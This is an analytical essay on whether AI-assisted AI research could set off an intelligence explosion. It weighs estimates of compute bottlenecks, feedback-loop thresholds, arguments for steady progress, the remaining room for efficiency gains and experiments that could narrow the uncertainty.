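In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the bottleneck in AI companies instead of borrowing a figure from manufacturing. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they measured how far the companies shifted towards compute as it became much cheaper relative to researchers.

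They expressed the result as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually holds back progress however much labour there is.

The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, compute would not be a hard bottleneck.

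They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Computing got cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

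If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that AI labour grow fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become so much easier to find as algorithms improve that a fixed team of humans could cause one without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, and nothing in the history of AI research suggests it.

The data can't show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For most of them, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data but leaves out the possibility that larger models require larger experiments.

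### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid having to choose a formula for labour and compute. The nine economists and AI researchers, including Whitfill and Wu, ask how much research effort rises when AI models improve. They measure capability on a combined benchmark scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and multiply three quantities:

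1. The return to research. They estimate that both efficiency and research inputs have been growing about threefold a year, so the return is about 1, and each doubling of efficiency takes about twice the effort of the last.
2. The effect of efficiency on capability. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. The effect of capability on research. Nobody has measured this properly, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

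Acceleration sustains itself if research effort at least doubles each time efficiency doubles. Over 4.5 points, research effort must rise by about 15% per point to meet this condition.

For comparison, they used the Anthropic poll in which research staff reported producing about four times as much with AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was small or uncertain. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the threshold. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about half.

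Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues from the amount of code merged at Anthropic that coding agents have at least doubled individual researchers' productivity. A twofold rise over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point. But the effect has been growing with each generation of models, so an average since 2025 may understate the current effect.

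The conclusion also depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate of threefold a year, but published estimates vary widely. Changing only that figure in their calculation gives:

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Return to research | Required rise in research effort per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach, on a fixed budget) | 0.4 | 36% |
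| 3-fold (the figure they used) | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold (Anson Ho's best guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

With Ho's figure, the measured 9% would already be enough. But his estimate includes gains from better data, and companies have been spending heavily on data, so research inputs have probably grown faster than threefold. OpenAI also said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs have grown faster, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

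In a note published with the paper in July, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose". They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might stop early but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they reasonably conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid one.

METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold, because AI can speed up research once without each gain leading to a bigger one. In the simple model, if doubling efficiency raises research effort by half, the next doubling takes about a third longer, unless companies also add people or chips.

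Running more copies of current agents adds less than the feedback model assumes, because agents soon run out of improvements they can find, as they did in the NanoGPT speedrun. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) models this pattern. If the pattern holds, using an efficiency gain to run twice as many agents would bring little extra progress. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the speedrun test left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends.

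Public records of discoveries don't show a takeoff in algorithms either. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities and some acceleration in mathematics, but no dramatic change in the rate at which people and AI systems publish optimisations, though AI companies may well be keeping their own optimisations secret.

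An acceleration could also affect only part of AI development. If AI is good at improving only one of two processes that contribute equally to training costs, Amdahl's law implies that total efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". They also think AI systems might get better quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, including improving algorithms, but much more slowly at others.

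### Gains that need larger training runs

A fixed supply of hardware limits training as well as experiments. Much of the past gain in efficiency came from a few methods that save more compute on larger training runs, so some of the gain that seems to come from research came from buying more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two formulas. Most models of self-improvement in effect treat capability as A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Doubling A then doubles capability, however small T is. In an extreme alternative, capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T stays at 1,000, better algorithms help until A reaches 1,000, then add nothing until T increases.

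Davidson and Houlden allowed for fixed hardware when they cut r from 3 to 1.7, but they based the size of the cut on image recognition. The figures for language models on a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ operations could justify a larger or smaller cut. If efficiency on that budget doubled every 13 months, as Forethought calculates, instead of every 8 months, the final value of r would be about 1.3. If it doubled every 18 months, as Gundlach calculates, r would be about 0.9. The disagreement over dates can therefore move r across the threshold between acceleration and slowdown.

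One reply is that researchers found methods suited to large budgets because their budgets were growing. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that improve training at its current size. Cunningham and colleagues mention that university laboratories already do this to some extent. More may therefore be possible on fixed hardware than past progress suggests, but this argument doesn't establish that enough of these methods exist.

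In his Epoch AI essay, Ho says he thinks earlier studies underestimated how fast software improves. Correcting this would raise estimates of r several-fold, but the studies also ignored the contribution of larger training runs, which would lower them. He suspects that large gains without more compute are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. But better data might provide such gains, for example if AI systems could build better practice tasks for training their successors. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in a year at roughly 15%, near the low end of Davidson's range.

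Forecasters have also considered a milder acceleration. In METR's small study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025), participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast over some two-year period before 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

### The case for steady progress

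The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) that AI will help build better AI without causing a takeoff. He expects large and socially disruptive advances, but thinks the trend will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight because friction will offset much of each gain.

His first concern is that agents are good at improving one number at a time, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the model's other abilities. He says that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training is in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design, but says it never changed his job.

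Second, Lambert expects diminishing returns from adding agents. A researcher who goes from working alone to directing three or four agents gains a lot. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to produce similar ideas. He uses Amdahl's law to argue that the intuition of a few top researchers and the time needed for experiments will limit how fast research advances.

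His third source of friction is resource allocation. Research competes with paying customers for chips, and people will continue to decide who gets them. Lambert doubts that any company would give an AI system billions of dollars' worth of compute to experiment with on its own.

These frictions are real, and the speedrun results support the second one. But the first two are limits of current agents. If AI systems learned to choose good research problems, they could assign the 300 tasks themselves. Lambert expects AI systems to have the same difficulty managing other agents, but he gives no evidence that it will be as severe for them. Even if friction removed half of every gain, progress could still speed up if the rest made the next gain come sooner.

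AI progress since 2023 doesn't fit a straight line very well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trends on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes the change to reasoning models, so the cause may have been one important new method rather than a feedback loop. Lambert predicted that 2026 would "feel like a huge step" as companies applied AI to the whole development process, but he expected the gains to level off afterwards. METR's finding for Anthropic fits both that prediction and the start of a longer acceleration, and only later data can distinguish the two.

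### How much room is left?

Even if r is well above 1, an explosion ends when software reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first AI systems able to take over AI research will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the best possible training efficiency.

One estimate uses human learning as a yardstick. A person's brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations between birth and the age of 30. If the first AI system about as capable as a human expert takes 10²⁸ operations to train, human learning is 10,000 times more efficient. Allowing for uncertainty, the estimate puts this gap at between 100 and 1 million times.

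They then ask how far human learning could itself be improved:

| Possible improvement | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a network as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Less time spent on irrelevant subjects | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
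| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these guesses gives a gain of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduced the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

The human brain is useful evidence that much more efficient learning is physically possible, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much more efficient. Neurons don't perform arithmetic operations, so the figure of 10²⁴ depends on how much computation we attribute to each connection between them. The comparison also leaves out evolution. A baby starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection, whereas a new AI model starts with random parameters. The brain's algorithm may also depend on its hardware. Davidson and Houlden note that the two evolved together, while an AI system improving itself on existing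 chips would have to use algorithms that suit those chips.

The gain from more data is the largest guess in the table and among the least certain. It comes from applying the Chinchilla rule of about 20 words or word fragments of training text per parameter to the brain's 10¹⁴ connections. Nobody knows whether brains follow anything like that rule.

Davidson and Houlden mention a roughly 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2, and found no example that was much larger. Even their lower estimate of the remaining room for improvement is a million-fold, far more than any past gain they found.

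Some kinds of gain are clearly more limited than others. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar point about optimisations for a particular set of chips and size of model. Each setup can only be improved so far, but engineers never run out of this work because the chips and models keep changing. On fixed hardware there would be fewer new setups, so these gains would probably run out sooner.

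The distance to the limit also affects how long any acceleration lasts. In Davidson and Houlden's model, if r starts at 1.2, acceleration stops after a tenfold gain when 6 orders of magnitude remain before the limit, and after a gain of about 460-fold when 16 remain.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Epoch AI researchers have argued that further analysis of historical data will add little, and they propose three kinds of experiments instead.

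An experiment could measure how much progress comes from data, as the Dwarkesh Podcast's team did on a small scale. If most of the gains came from better data, estimates of r based on the number of people designing algorithms would be misleading.

Another experiment would test whether compute is a bottleneck by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing the improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, and using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

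But we would learn very little about ρ by doubling the labour. In Davidson's formula, doubling it raises the pace by 41% if ρ is 0, by 40% if ρ is −0.2 and by 38% if ρ is −0.4. No realistic experiment or survey could detect such small differences. With 100 times the labour, the pace would be 10 times today's if ρ is 0 and 6 times if ρ is −0.2, a difference that an experiment might detect. A company couldn't hire 100 times as many researchers for a test, but it could run 100 times as many agents, provided the extra agents did useful work.

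The third proposal is to test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If researchers could predict this reliably, they would need fewer near-frontier experiments, and compute would be less of a bottleneck. Ho also wants researchers to repeat the kind of ablations that Gundlach and colleagues ran, but with much more compute, and to measure progress in post-training better.

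Only a few companies can afford experiments at the largest scale, and they already hold much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their training efficiency is improving, what share of their technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. Outsiders don't know even roughly how much compute goes to research compared with training. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much compute as training, but a later Epoch AI estimate suggests that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much as its final training runs.
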